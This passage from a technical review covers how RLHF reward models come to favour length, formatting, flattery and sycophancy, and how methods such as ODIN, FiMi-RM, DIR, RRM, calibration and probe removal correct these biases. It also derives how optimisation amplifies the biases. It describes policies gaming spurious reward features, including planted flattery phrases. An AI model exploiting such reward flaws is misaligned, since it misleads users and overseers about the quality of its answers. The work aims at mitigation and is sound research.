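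For example, let C = U + e₁ and L = U + e₂, where U, e₁, e₂ and the noise in Ĉ are independent with variance 1. Least squares gives the reward 1.2Ĉ + 0.4L. The slope of Ĉ on L is 0.5, the slope of Y on L is 1, and the residual regression again gives Ĉ a weight of 1.2. Partialling-out therefore implies a length effect of 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as least squares. There are then three possible rewards.

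| Reward | Effect of one unit of padding | Mean squared error against 2C |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both terms: 1.2Ĉ + 0.4L | +0.4 | 2.40 |
| Drop the length term: 1.2Ĉ | 0 | 2.72 |
| Use the content residual: 1.2(Ĉ − 0.5L) | −0.6 | 4.40 |

A zero weight thus requires someone to discard the length term. Discarding it is right here because padding has no value in the simulation, but we know that from how the data were generated, not from the estimator. Using the residual itself as the reward would penalise length and predict quality much less well.

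Least squares gives length a spurious weight because Ĉ is a noisy measure of content and length carries information about quality that Ĉ misses. With a perfect measure of content, ordinary least squares would give content a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0 without any correction. Neyman orthogonality does not correct this kind of measurement error, so partialling-out still gives content a weight of 1.2 instead of 2. Fokoué calculates how much reward an adversary could gain by inflating length but does not optimise a policy.

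### A loss with length as the nuisance

No published study appears to have trained a language-model reward with a Neyman-orthogonal loss in which length is the nuisance. The simplest version is not hard to write down. Let D be the difference between two responses in some measure of content that excludes length, and let S contain the prompt and both lengths. Z is 1 if the rater chooses the first response. Suppose that

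P(Z = 1 | D, S) = σ(θD + b(S)),

where θ, the weight on content, is the target and b is the effect of length.

The residual-on-residual method from the partially linear model does not carry over to choices. With numerical marks, subtracting the average mark at each length removes the length effect. With choices, the length effect also changes how much content affects the chance of being chosen, because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Let θ = 1, and let D be +1 or −1 equally often at every length. Where b = 0, better content raises the chance of being chosen from 27% to 73%, or 46 points. Where b = 2, it raises the chance from 73% to 95%, or 22 points. A regression on residuals would therefore find an effect less than half as large where b = 2 as where b = 0, even with perfect nuisance estimates.

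Working in log-odds doesn't solve the problem either. In the group with b = 2, the first response wins 84% of the time overall, which is 1.67 in log-odds. Subtracting 1.67 would leave a sixth of the length effect in place. Ferrara and colleagues' planted data contain a similar discrepancy. The bias towards woman-coded names was 0.95 when the two answers were otherwise identical, but 0.71 across all pairs that differed in the attribute. The second figure is lower because differences in quality add variation and pull the average choice towards 50%.

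An orthogonal loss has to take the curve into account, which it can do as follows.

1. Split the comparisons into two parts. On the first, fit θ̃ and b̃ by ordinary maximum likelihood and compute the predicted probability p̃ for each comparison.
2. On the same part, estimate m(S), the average of D given S, with each comparison weighted by p̃(1 − p̃).
3. On the second part, choose θ to minimise the log loss with log-odds θ·(D − m̃(S)) + h̃(S), where h̃ = b̃ + θ̃·m̃ stays fixed.
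4. Swap the two parts and average the two estimates of θ.
5. Score a single response by θ̂ times its content measure, without subtracting m̃.

At the true values, the log-odds in step 3 equal θD + b(S). The gradient with respect to θ is the average of (p − Z)(D − m(S)). A small error Δh in h changes this gradient by E[p(1 − p)·Δh(S)·(D − m(S))], which is zero because m is the weighted average of D at each S. A small error in m produces a term of the same form and a term in E[(p − Z)·Δm(S)], and both are zero. The loss is therefore orthogonal to both nuisance functions. BA-DPO resembles step 1 alone, except that a policy replaces θ and b is reduced to one number per annotator.

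For a numerical check, suppose the longer response has better content in 80% of pairs. Let θ = 1, and let being longer add 0.5 to the log-odds. If D is 1 when the longer response has better content and −1 otherwise, its plain average is 0.6 but its weighted average m is 0.43. The table assumes unlimited data and errors of the stated size in both b̃ and m̃. The plug-in estimate inserts b̃ into the ordinary log loss, and the orthogonal estimate uses this plug-in value as θ̃.

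| Error in b̃ and m̃ | Plug-in estimate of θ | Orthogonal estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.958 | 1.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.979 | 1.003 |

Both errors shrink at the same rates as in the partially linear model. The weights in step 2 are essential. If the unweighted average of 0.6 replaced m, an error of 0.1 in h̃ would shift the estimate by about 0.02, and that shift would shrink only in proportion to the error.

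The sketch requires an existing content measure. If that measure is noisy, θ̂ has the problem shown in Fokoué's simulation. The estimate is also ill-conditioned, as in the partially linear model, when content and length nearly always vary together.

If the reward model is a neural network that reads the whole response, the single number θ becomes a function q(x,y). Step 2 then has to subtract the weighted average of q(x,y₁) − q(x,y₂), given the prompt and the lengths, from that difference. The average changes whenever q does, so a second network would have to keep estimating it during training. The subtraction also removes anything that depends only on the prompt and the lengths, so the loss cannot rule out a q that strongly rewards long answers. The designer would still need one of the earlier rules for separating q from b.

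## Reward models built or corrected to ignore length and format

To make a reward model ignore length, developers have mostly added a penalty during training, changed the comparisons, or corrected the scores of a finished model, rather than using an orthogonal loss. These methods provide most of the evidence on the second premise, that training can remove the reward's dependence on length in the available data.

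### Penalties during training

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output heads that read the same internal representation h of the prompt and response. One computes a quality reward r_Q = w_Q·h and the other a length reward r_L = w_L·h. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum, and training adds two penalties:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L) and |w_Q · w_L|,

where ρ is the Pearson correlation within a batch. The first penalty pushes length out of the quality head and into the length head. The second pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle. After training, developers discard the length head and optimise the policy against r_Q alone.

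Chen and colleagues call the second penalty an orthogonality loss, but like the similar penalty in ALBM, it is not the Neyman condition. Perpendicular weights can still produce correlated rewards. If h has two components with a correlation of 0.8, and w_Q uses only the first and w_L only the second, the weights are perpendicular but the rewards still have a correlation of 0.8. Separating the rewards therefore depends mostly on the correlation penalty, and in ODIN's tests adding the second penalty changed accuracy by about a point.

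Zero correlation still allows a curved dependence on length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, try to remove that too. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network f to predict its scores from length alone, by maximising the correlation between f(L) and r. Training then alternates every eight steps between updating f and updating the reward model, whose loss is now

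Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(r, f(L))|.

The highest correlation that any function of length can have with r is √(Var E[r | L] / Var r), and E[r | L] itself reaches it. If f fits perfectly and the penalty falls to zero, E[r | L] must therefore be constant. In practice, the penalty only applies to correlation with the current f, so the reward model could shift to a different function of length until f is updated, which is why the two networks are trained alternately.

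The fitted curve shows why a linear penalty corrects length bias poorly. In Zhao and colleagues' data, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Suppose the bias rises linearly from 0 to 2 points over the first 100 tokens, then stays constant. A penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens would remove the bias from responses of up to 100 tokens but score a 200-token response 2 points too low.

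Wang and colleagues penalise differences in the whole distribution of rewards, not just its mean. They sort responses into length bins and add

λ · Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r))

over all pairs of bins m and m′, where P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the averages of any function, from a chosen class, under two distributions. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The penalty thus aims at independence between the reward and the length bin, but leaves any dependence within a bin alone. Wang and colleagues want counterfactual invariance, and they acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition for it under their causal diagram.

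In an experiment with flattery, the penalty worked much better when applied separately to chosen and rejected responses than when applied across all responses. Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 93% of test prompts. That share fell to 63% with the penalty across all responses and to 20% with the separate penalties. A reward that ranked every pair correctly would still be correlated with the phrase, because 80% of the responses containing it were chosen. Full independence therefore conflicts with accuracy here, but independence within each group does not. The separate penalties did worse in a similar test on film reviews, where the policy had to classify sentiment. They lowered average accuracy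 on reviews that mentioned the biased concept from 74% to 58%, while the penalty across all responses raised it to 88%.

Li and colleagues' method, DIR, penalises the mutual information between response length and the reward model's representations. Predicting the exact length of a response from its representation proved too hard, so they use a binary label b, which records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. A small classifier learns to predict b from the difference between the two representations. The debiasing term is the average log-probability that the classifier gives the true label, minus the average it gives labels taken from other pairs in the batch. If the classifier is accurate, this term is an upper bound on the mutual information between b and the difference in representations, and the reward model learns to reduce it while fitting the preferences.

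DIR and the MMD penalty impose different kinds of independence. Under DIR, if the difference in representations carries no information about b, the margin between the chosen and rejected scores has the same distribution whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. The reward model is then equally accurate in both cases. Because b records only which response is longer, and not by how much, DIR's penalty treats a gap of 5 tokens like a gap of 500.

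CausalRM also uses a second network during training. It trains adversarially to separate the factors that should determine the reward from those that should not, instead of penalising one measured feature.

### Changing the comparisons

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, leave the loss alone and add training pairs. They distinguish a contextual signal, which depends on how well a response answers its prompt, from artifacts such as length, bold text or stock phrases, which are visible without the prompt. For each prompt, they bring in responses written for other prompts and label the new pairs by two rules:

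- a response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, even if it lost its original comparison;
- two responses written for other prompts tie.

Length cannot predict the winner in the first kind of pair, because chosen and rejected responses appear equally often on each side. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons, and the chosen response was longer in about 60% of them. They kept the added pairs that their first reward model misjudged by at least 0.2 in probability, which brought the total to 2.4 million comparisons.

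The paper's proposition that training on these data removes the causal effect of artifacts on the predicted preference is too strong. A model could first check whether each response fits the prompt, and prefer the longer one only when both do. It would then label every added pair correctly while keeping its length bias on ordinary comparisons. The extra pairs make length less useful on average and encourage the model to use the prompt, but they do not ensure that it ignores length.

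Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, still rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat pairs but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The ties contributed little to the trained policy's length-controlled win rate, which was 52.5% with them and 51.7% without them. Ties between unrelated answers only teach the model that features such as length don't matter when both answers are off-topic. Training on ties between a response and a longer version with the same content would address length bias more directly.

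Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer. Some rewrites kept the content but changed the length, for example by adding or cutting filler, while others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details. A classifier then checked whether the rewriting had preserved the meaning.

Kim and colleagues count a pair of responses as length-biased if a reference reward model prefers the longer response A to the shorter response B, but its preference reverses for most of the same-content variants. This happened in 47% of pairs. For each such pair, they train the new reward model to prefer B to A′, which has A's content but B's length, and to prefer A to A″, which has worse content but A's length. This training is meant to produce counterfactual invariance under these particular edits.

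The corrected preference for B over A′ comes from the reference reward model, not from people, because Kim and colleagues discarded the original labels and scored the pairs again. If the rewriting removed something useful from A, the reversal might reflect lost content instead of length bias. The longer response had also won in every starting pair, so the corrections all push in one direction and could produce a bias towards brevity.

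### Correcting a finished reward model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores without any retraining. They assume that the learned reward is a sum,

r(x,y) = r*(x,y) + b(L),

where r* is the reward they want and b is a smooth function of length. They estimate the average reward at each length by local regression, which fits a weighted line around each point and gives nearby responses more weight. Subtracting the resulting curve gives the calibrated reward. The calculation takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses.

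The calibration makes the reward's conditional mean constant across lengths. Huang and colleagues assume that the true reward r* also has the same average at every length, since otherwise b would not equal the fitted curve (up to a constant). This assumption is false in the earlier example where useful content takes up space, and there the calibration would halve the reward for content and penalise harmless padding.

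Across 33 reward models, the method reduced the average absolute rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed length penalty reduced it only to 0.21, because one penalty cannot suit models whose scores have different scales. Accuracy improved for most models and fell by no more than about a point for the rest. A variant that applies the fixed penalty first and then the calibration produced the best-known result, an average gain of 3.1 points.

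*One Bias After Another* removes length from the model's internal representation. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues took correct answers to school maths problems and asked a language model to make them more verbose, which raised the average length from 171 to 477 words. They then calculated the average representation of the verbose answers, μ₊, and of the concise ones, μ₋. The normalised difference p = (μ₊ − μ₋)/‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ is their probe, a direction in the representation that corresponds to verbosity. The correction deletes that direction from the representation h of every response:

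h_new = h − (p·h)p.

The reward is usually a linear function of h. In that case, the average score gap between the verbose and concise answers is w·(μ₊ − μ₋), where w is the reward head's weight vector. Since μ₊ − μ₋ points along p, the correction removes all of it, and the average gap becomes exactly zero on the answers used to build the probe. This is weaker than counterfactual invariance because it constrains only the average effect of one kind of edit, and individual answers can still gain or lose score from becoming more verbose.

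CIRM, another intervention inside the network, works on individual neurons instead of a direction that may combine many of them.

The table summarises what each method aims for. Its last column distinguishes training a policy from selecting the best of several responses.

| Method | Property imposed | Features tested | Policy optimised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Zero correlation | Length | Yes: PPO and ReMax |
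| FiMi-RM | Constant conditional mean | Length | Yes: DPO; also best-of-8 |
| MMD penalty | Independence across bins, overall or within chosen and rejected | Length, flattery, concepts, demographic groups | Yes: PPO |
| DIR | Same score margins whether the chosen response is longer or shorter | Length, flattery, bold text, lists | Yes, for length: PPO and DPO |
| RRM | No use of features visible without the prompt | Length, a planted phrase | Yes: DPO; also best-of-8 and best-of-64 |
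| Rewritten pairs | Invariance to edits of length | Length | Yes: PPO |
| Local regression | Constant conditional mean | Length, markdown | Yes, for length: DPO |
| Probe removal | Zero average effect of an edit | Length, hedging, answer position | No: best-of-n only |

### How much length dependence remained

Methods that remove the influence of length or format often succeed when judged by the statistic they target. ODIN's quality reward had a correlation of −0.03 with length on test data, and its rank correlations were also close to zero. Ignoring length lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% for an ordinary reward model to 69.2% for ODIN.

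DIR is an exception, lowering the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench, a benchmark of reward models, only from 0.533 to 0.468. Most of the correlation remained, though Li and colleagues describe the mitigation as effective because none of the alternatives they tested did better. In the training data, chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). This may partly explain the small drop, because the penalty may have acted on a different dependence on length from the one on RM-Bench. Some of the remaining correlation could also reflect quality, or differences between prompts.

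A harder test splits comparisons by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response. The first two rows below come from Chen and colleagues' tests on OpenAssistant, and the others from Zhao and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Base model | Reward model | Overall accuracy | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
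| Vicuna-7B | ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

ODIN on Vicuna-7B still picked the longer response in most of the pairs where people had chosen the shorter one, even though the correlation between its reward and length was almost zero. This is possible because the correlation pools responses to different prompts, while each comparison involves only one prompt. FiMi-RM came much closer to being equally accurate whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter response. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary model's on Qwen2.5-7B and slightly higher on Gemma2-9B.

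However, equal accuracy does not prove that a reward is unbiased. Suppose a judge always picks the response with better content, and better content adds 1 to the log-odds that raters choose a response.

- If the longer response is better in half of the pairs but raters add 0.5 to its log-odds, the judge agrees with them in 68% of the pairs where they chose the longer response and 77% of those where they chose the shorter one.
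- If raters have no length bias but the longer response is better in 80% of the pairs, the figures are 92% and 40%.

The perfect judge ignores length in both cases. ODIN's unequal accuracy could therefore reflect real differences in quality as well as leftover bias, and a method that forces the two accuracy figures to match could discard information about quality. Zhao and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they question whether human preference should have zero correlation with length, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

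A reward model can also lose its length bias without learning to judge content. Kim and colleagues selected pairs from Chatbot Arena in which users preferred a much shorter response. Their baseline reward model agreed with the users in 25% of these pairs. Full fine-tuning on the rewritten data raised agreement to 49%, which is a big reduction in length bias but only about what chance would give. On the first version of RewardBench, which compares two responses at a time, so that chance is again 50%, the baseline averaged 49% and the fully fine-tuned model 51%. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which updated only a small set of added weights, left agreement on the Arena pairs at 25%.

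Probe removal has the clearest test, because Fein and colleagues varied length while holding correctness fixed. They compared how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise and when it was verbose. The two rates differed significantly for every model. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. Removing the probe direction narrowed the gap for both kinds of model without lowering accuracy on the concise answers or significantly reducing it on RewardBench 2, a harder general benchmark. Probe removal therefore suits the newest models better than a method that assumes longer answers always score too high.

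These results support a limited form of the second premise. Training or correction can remove length dependence according to a chosen measure, usually with little loss of accuracy, but success on one measure does not carry over to the others.

### Results for trained policies

Most of these studies also optimised a policy and found that its answers became shorter and better. Three used versions of the length-controlled win rate and included ODIN as a baseline. Their opponents and judges differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last column compares the new method with the ordinary reward model.

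| Study and optimisation | Ordinary | ODIN | New method | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DPO, Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% | −29% |
| Zhao and colleagues, best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.6% | −15% |
| Zhao and colleagues, best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | 62.9% | 63.5% | 66.7% | −29% |
| Zhao and colleagues, DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 58.9% | 62.2% | −30% |
| Zhao and colleagues, DPO, Gemma2-9B | 57.4% | 58.0% | 59.5% | −32% |
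| Kim and colleagues, PPO, OpenLLaMA-3B | 19.0% | 12.2% | 37.2% | −45% |

The new methods also raised the uncorrected win rate in every row, by 2 to 6 points. This is good evidence that the shorter answers were not worse, because the uncorrected measure tends to favour long ones. ODIN's results are much less consistent. It gained 15 points in one study, gained almost nothing in some tests and lost 7 points in another. The base models, data and implementations all differed, and each team compared ODIN with its own method. Still, a reward model's low correlation with length is evidently a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be.

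Kim and colleagues' result is the hardest to interpret because their reward model was close to chance on RewardBench, yet the policy's length-controlled win rate nearly doubled. The reward model may give a useful signal on the kinds of prompt used in the policy test, which its average accuracy would not show. Another possible explanation is that the policy benefited mainly from learning to stop earlier.

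Chen and colleagues ran the broadest policy comparison. They trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's ratings against average length, because a single setting could favour one method by chance. A stronger KL penalty limited length but also lowered the ratings. Clipping high rewards helped only with careful tuning, and a direct length penalty helped less than ODIN. At any average length of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with ODIN had higher ratings than the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even with clipping and a length penalty added to the ordinary model's training. Eight students preferred ODIN's answers when the policies compared had similar average lengths.

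Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage over an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, across PPO runs with different settings. Huang and colleagues' calibration raised the length-controlled win rate after DPO by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 points for Gemma-2-9B.

DIR raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 66.2 when Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. About three-quarters of that increase came from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. An ordinary open reward model raised accuracy on that benchmark to 49%, so most of the trivia gain does not depend on removing length bias.

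When Liu and colleagues increased best-of-n selection from 8 to 64 responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 47.7% to 62.8% with RRM, but only from 36.9% to 40.5% with the ordinary reward model. Average length with RRM stayed at 1,770 characters. This suggests that selection was finding better answers instead of longer ones, but it is only a small amount of evidence about stronger optimisation because best-of-64 is only about 3.2 nats from the original policy.

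### Similarities to double machine learning

Several of these methods contain a step from double machine learning. Huang and colleagues subtract the average reward at each length, which gives the same kind of residual as Y − ℓ(X) in the partially linear model. FiMi-RM's small network learns a similar average, but FiMi-RM uses this average in a penalty instead of subtracting it. DIR's classifier resembles a model of the feature given the content, but DIR also uses it only to define a penalty.

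None of these steps makes the final reward Neyman-orthogonal. If the fitted length curve is b + sΔ instead of b, the calibrated reward is wrong by −sΔ(L), which is proportional to s. For instance, if the curve is 0.2 too low for very long responses, those responses keep a bonus of 0.2. The residual-on-residual method avoids a first-order error in a single weight by also removing the part of content that length predicts. The calibration doesn't remove that part, and it estimates a whole reward function rather than a single weight.

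ODIN has the same structure as the earlier model, with a target q and a length effect b. Requiring the quality head r_Q to be uncorrelated with length helps separate q from b, which ordinary comparisons cannot do. But ODIN fits both heads together with the ordinary log loss, which is generally not orthogonal, so an error in the length head has a first-order effect on the quality head. The correlation penalty does not fix this because it is unweighted and applies to individual responses instead of pairs.

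These methods also lack cross-fitting. Huang and colleagues fit their curve to the same 5,970 RewardBench responses they correct and evaluate. This probably does little harm, since a smooth curve through thousands of points barely depends on any one of them, and the fit does not use the preference labels. The risk is greater for FiMi-RM and DIR, where a reward model with billions of parameters trains against a small network on the same comparisons. The reward model's dependence on length could become undetectable in those comparisons but remain in new ones. Fitting the small network on separate data, in rotation, would help to detect this.

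Probe removal keeps the data used to estimate the probe partly separate from the data it corrects. Fein and colleagues build the length probe from edited maths answers and apply it to general benchmarks, so the probe does not depend on the scores it corrects there. This is not cross-fitting, because the two datasets come from different distributions and never swap roles. This separation protects against overfitting but relies on verbosity having the same direction in both datasets.

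The methods also differ in how they handle overlap. Huang and colleagues assume that the data contain enough responses at nearby lengths. This assumption is easy to satisfy, but it doesn't ensure that similar content occurs at different lengths. Kim and colleagues rewrite responses to create pairs with similar content but different lengths. An orthogonal loss would still need such pairs, and rewriting could supply them.

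### Formatting and other biases

The evidence on formatting is thinner. Huang and colleagues applied their calibration to the number of headings, lists and bold passages, which raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.9 points. They did not report training a policy on the format-corrected reward.

Li and colleagues planted a format bias by adding training pairs in which a response with bold text or a list was preferred to a version without it. These pairs made up only about 2% of the data, but the ordinary reward model scored bold text higher in 89% of test pairs and lists higher in 92.5%. DIR lowered these figures to 51% and 52%, close to the ideal of 50%. The DIR model was more accurate than the ordinary model in three categories of RewardBench and less accurate in one. DIR removed this bias far more completely than length bias, probably because the planted bias was clearly labelled and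 unrelated to quality.

Correcting for several features at once can weaken the correction for each. On data with planted flattery, DIR's length penalty alone lowered the correlation with length from 0.48 to 0.42, but adding a flattery penalty raised it to 0.44. Accuracy on pairs with a flattering wrong answer was 88.6% with only the flattery penalty and 84.4% with both, still above the ordinary model's 82.6%.

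Fein and colleagues' survey of five reward models, four of them near the state of the art, suggests that length is one of the easier biases to correct. The models also penalised uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and every model preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged one. The order of the answers also affected scores. As with length, removing a single direction reduced both biases.

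Two other biases, sycophancy and sensitivity to style, resisted this treatment. Sycophantic reward models favour agreement with the user, and style-sensitive ones score text higher or lower when it resembles the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are entangled with quality and with one another, so removing one direction may redirect the bias instead of eliminating it.

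## From an insensitive reward to the behaviour of the optimised policy

The argument's third premise is that a correction made on existing data still holds on the optimised policy's responses. Most experiments with trained policies report only one or a few settings, so they give little evidence about how length changes as optimisation gets stronger. But the optimal policy has an exact formula, so we can derive the change in length from the reward. The results on length drift below are derived this way for the optimal policy, which algorithms such as PPO only approximate.

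### Deriving the length drift

At optimisation strength t = 1/β, the optimal policy given earlier becomes

π_t(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(t·r(x,y)) / Z_t(x),

where Z_t(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Write E_t and Cov_t for averages and covariances under this policy. The derivation has three steps.

1. Take the logarithm and differentiate in t. The reference policy drops out, and the derivative of log Z_t(x) is E_t[r|x], so log π_t(y|x) changes at the rate r(x,y) − E_t[r|x].
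2. The probability of each response therefore changes at the rate π_t(y|x)·(r(x,y) − E_t[r|x]).
3. Multiply by the length of each response and add up over all responses to the prompt:

dE_t[L|x]/dt = E_t[L·(r − E_t[r|x]) | x] = Cov_t(r, L | x).

Average length therefore rises whenever reward and length are positively correlated for that prompt under the current policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same identity for any bounded feature of a response. The identity is a standard property of exponential families, the class of distributions that π_t belongs to. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form of the optimal policy to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

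At t = 0 the policy is the reference policy, so for weak optimisation

E_t[L|x] = E_0[L|x] + t·Cov_0(r, L|x) + terms in t² and higher.

A reward with zero covariance with length under the reference policy removes the first-order drift in length, which is the strongest argument for making the two uncorrelated. The argument is stronger still if reward and length are jointly normal, because the exponential weighting then leaves their covariance unchanged and the drift is exactly t·Cov_0(r, L|x) at every t. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with length. At t = 5, average length has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. Removing the correlation would eliminate this increase, and a leftover correlation of 0.02 would change length by only 0.1 standard deviations. Small errors in the correction are therefore tolerable in the jointly normal case, and a more accurate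 estimate of the length effect directly reduces the drift.

Shapira and colleagues tested the sign of this prediction on another feature, agreement with a user's false belief. For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance has the same sign as the gap in average reward between responses with it and responses without it. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The sign of the gap predicted the direction of these changes even though the gap was measured on answers from a different model than the one under selection.

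### Why pooled correlation is not enough

The covariance in the identity is for a single prompt, whereas most published length correlations pool responses to many prompts. The two are related by

Cov(r, L) = E_x[Cov(r, L | x)] + Cov_x(E[r|x], E[L|x]).

Only the first term affects the policy. The second reflects differences between prompts, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged because the constant cancels in Z_t(x). Preference comparisons don't identify those constants, so part of any pooled correlation is arbitrary.

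In the earlier two-prompt example, the longer answer to each prompt had 200 more words and scored 2 points higher. The first term is +100 and the second is −100, so the pooled covariance is zero. If the reference policy writes both answers to each prompt equally often, the optimal policy's answers are 100·tanh(t) words longer on average, or 76 words at t = 1.

Data on AI judges show how far pooled and grouped correlations can differ. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) correlated the length of 1,200 responses with their sycophancy scores. The pooled rank correlation was +0.18, but within prompt categories it ranged from −0.16, for users seeking praise, to +0.55, for users claiming authority. The study grouped responses by category rather than by single prompt and scored sycophancy rather than reward, but pooling would hide the same kind of variation in a reward model.

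The two measures can also agree. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic dataset for training chat models, scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and found a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The reward model scored the longest response highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, but a correlation of about 0.3 would produce the 30.8% figure if length and reward were jointly normal within each prompt. The length preference within prompts was therefore probably about as strong as the pooled correlation suggests, and it would grow under optimisation.

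The covariance must also be zero on the reference policy's own responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that a correction made on the audit distribution does not ensure this. In one test in *One Bias After Another*, a length correction raised a reward model's rank correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 when applied outside the data used to build it.

### A derived example with equal means and unequal spread

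Suppose a designer gets all of this right, and the covariance is zero for every prompt under the reference policy. Differentiating the identity again gives the second-order term,

(t²/2) · Cov_0(L, (r − E_0[r|x])² | x).

Whether optimisation changes response length depends on how the spread of the reward varies with length. If long responses receive more very high scores and more very low scores than short ones, the policy moves towards long responses even though their average score is no higher.

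An exactly solvable case is r = ε(1 + aL), where length L and ε are independent standard normal variables under the reference policy and a is positive. At every length, the reward has mean zero and standard deviation |1 + aL|, so its covariance with length is zero.

1. Averaging exp(tr) over ε at a fixed length gives exp(t²(1 + aL)²/2).
2. The policy's density over length is therefore proportional to exp(−L²/2 + t²(1 + aL)²/2).
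3. Completing the square gives a normal density with variance 1/(1 − a²t²) and mean at²/(1 − a²t²).

The table uses a = 0.3 and compares this reward with an uncorrected reward that increases by 0.3 per standard deviation of length and also has a part independent of length. The last column gives the unequal-spread policy's KL divergence from the reference.

| t | Length drift, unequal spread | Length drift, uncorrected linear bias | KL divergence, unequal spread |
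|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.1 nats |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.7 nats |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.60 | 7.0 nats |

At t = 0.5, removing the difference in means halves the drift. From about t = 0.9, the reward with equal means lengthens responses more than the linear bias would have. As t approaches 1/a, about 3.3, the drift grows without bound, though in practice the maximum response length limits it.

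This happens because exponential weighting adds a bonus for spread in the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that, for an uncertain reward, optimising against exp(r/β) is equivalent to using an effective reward of β·log E[exp(r/β)], which is never less than the mean. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the effective reward is the mean plus tσ²/2. The same algebra applies to variation among responses of the same length. In the example at t = 1, the bonus is 0.5 at average length and 0.85 at one standard deviation above it.

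The spread of scores could plausibly vary with length. If each sentence adds an independent amount to the score, the variance grows with the number of sentences even when the average contribution is zero. ODIN, FiMi-RM and local regression would miss this difference in spread, but the MMD penalty can detect it.

Whether the drift does harm depends on what ε measures. If ε measures real quality, the best answers are more often long, and the drift towards longer answers is what the designer wants. If ε is error in the reward model, the answers get longer without getting better, and the length bias has returned even though the reward passed the usual tests.

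A fixed length penalty cannot solve the problem, because the right penalty depends on t. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a binary feature from becoming more common. For "long" as the feature, it is

λ = (1/t) · log(E_0[exp(tr) | long] / E_0[exp(tr) | short]),

or zero if that is negative. Suppose half of the reference responses are short, with normally distributed scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7, and half are long, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. The formula gives λ = 0.6t. Without a penalty, the share of long responses rises from 50% to 65% at t = 1 and 92% at t = 2. A penalty of 0.6 holds the share at 50% at t = 1, but is too large for weaker optimisation and too small for stronger.

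Even the direction of the early drift can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which one group of responses always scores 1, while the other usually scores 0 but occasionally scores very high. If the short responses are the first group and 5% of the long responses score 10, the long responses average only 0.5, so the reward's covariance with length is negative and the policy starts by getting shorter. By about t = 0.14 the few very high scores have offset the difference in means and the share of long responses is back to its initial 50%. By t = 0.5 it is 84%.

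### The same drift in best-of-n selection

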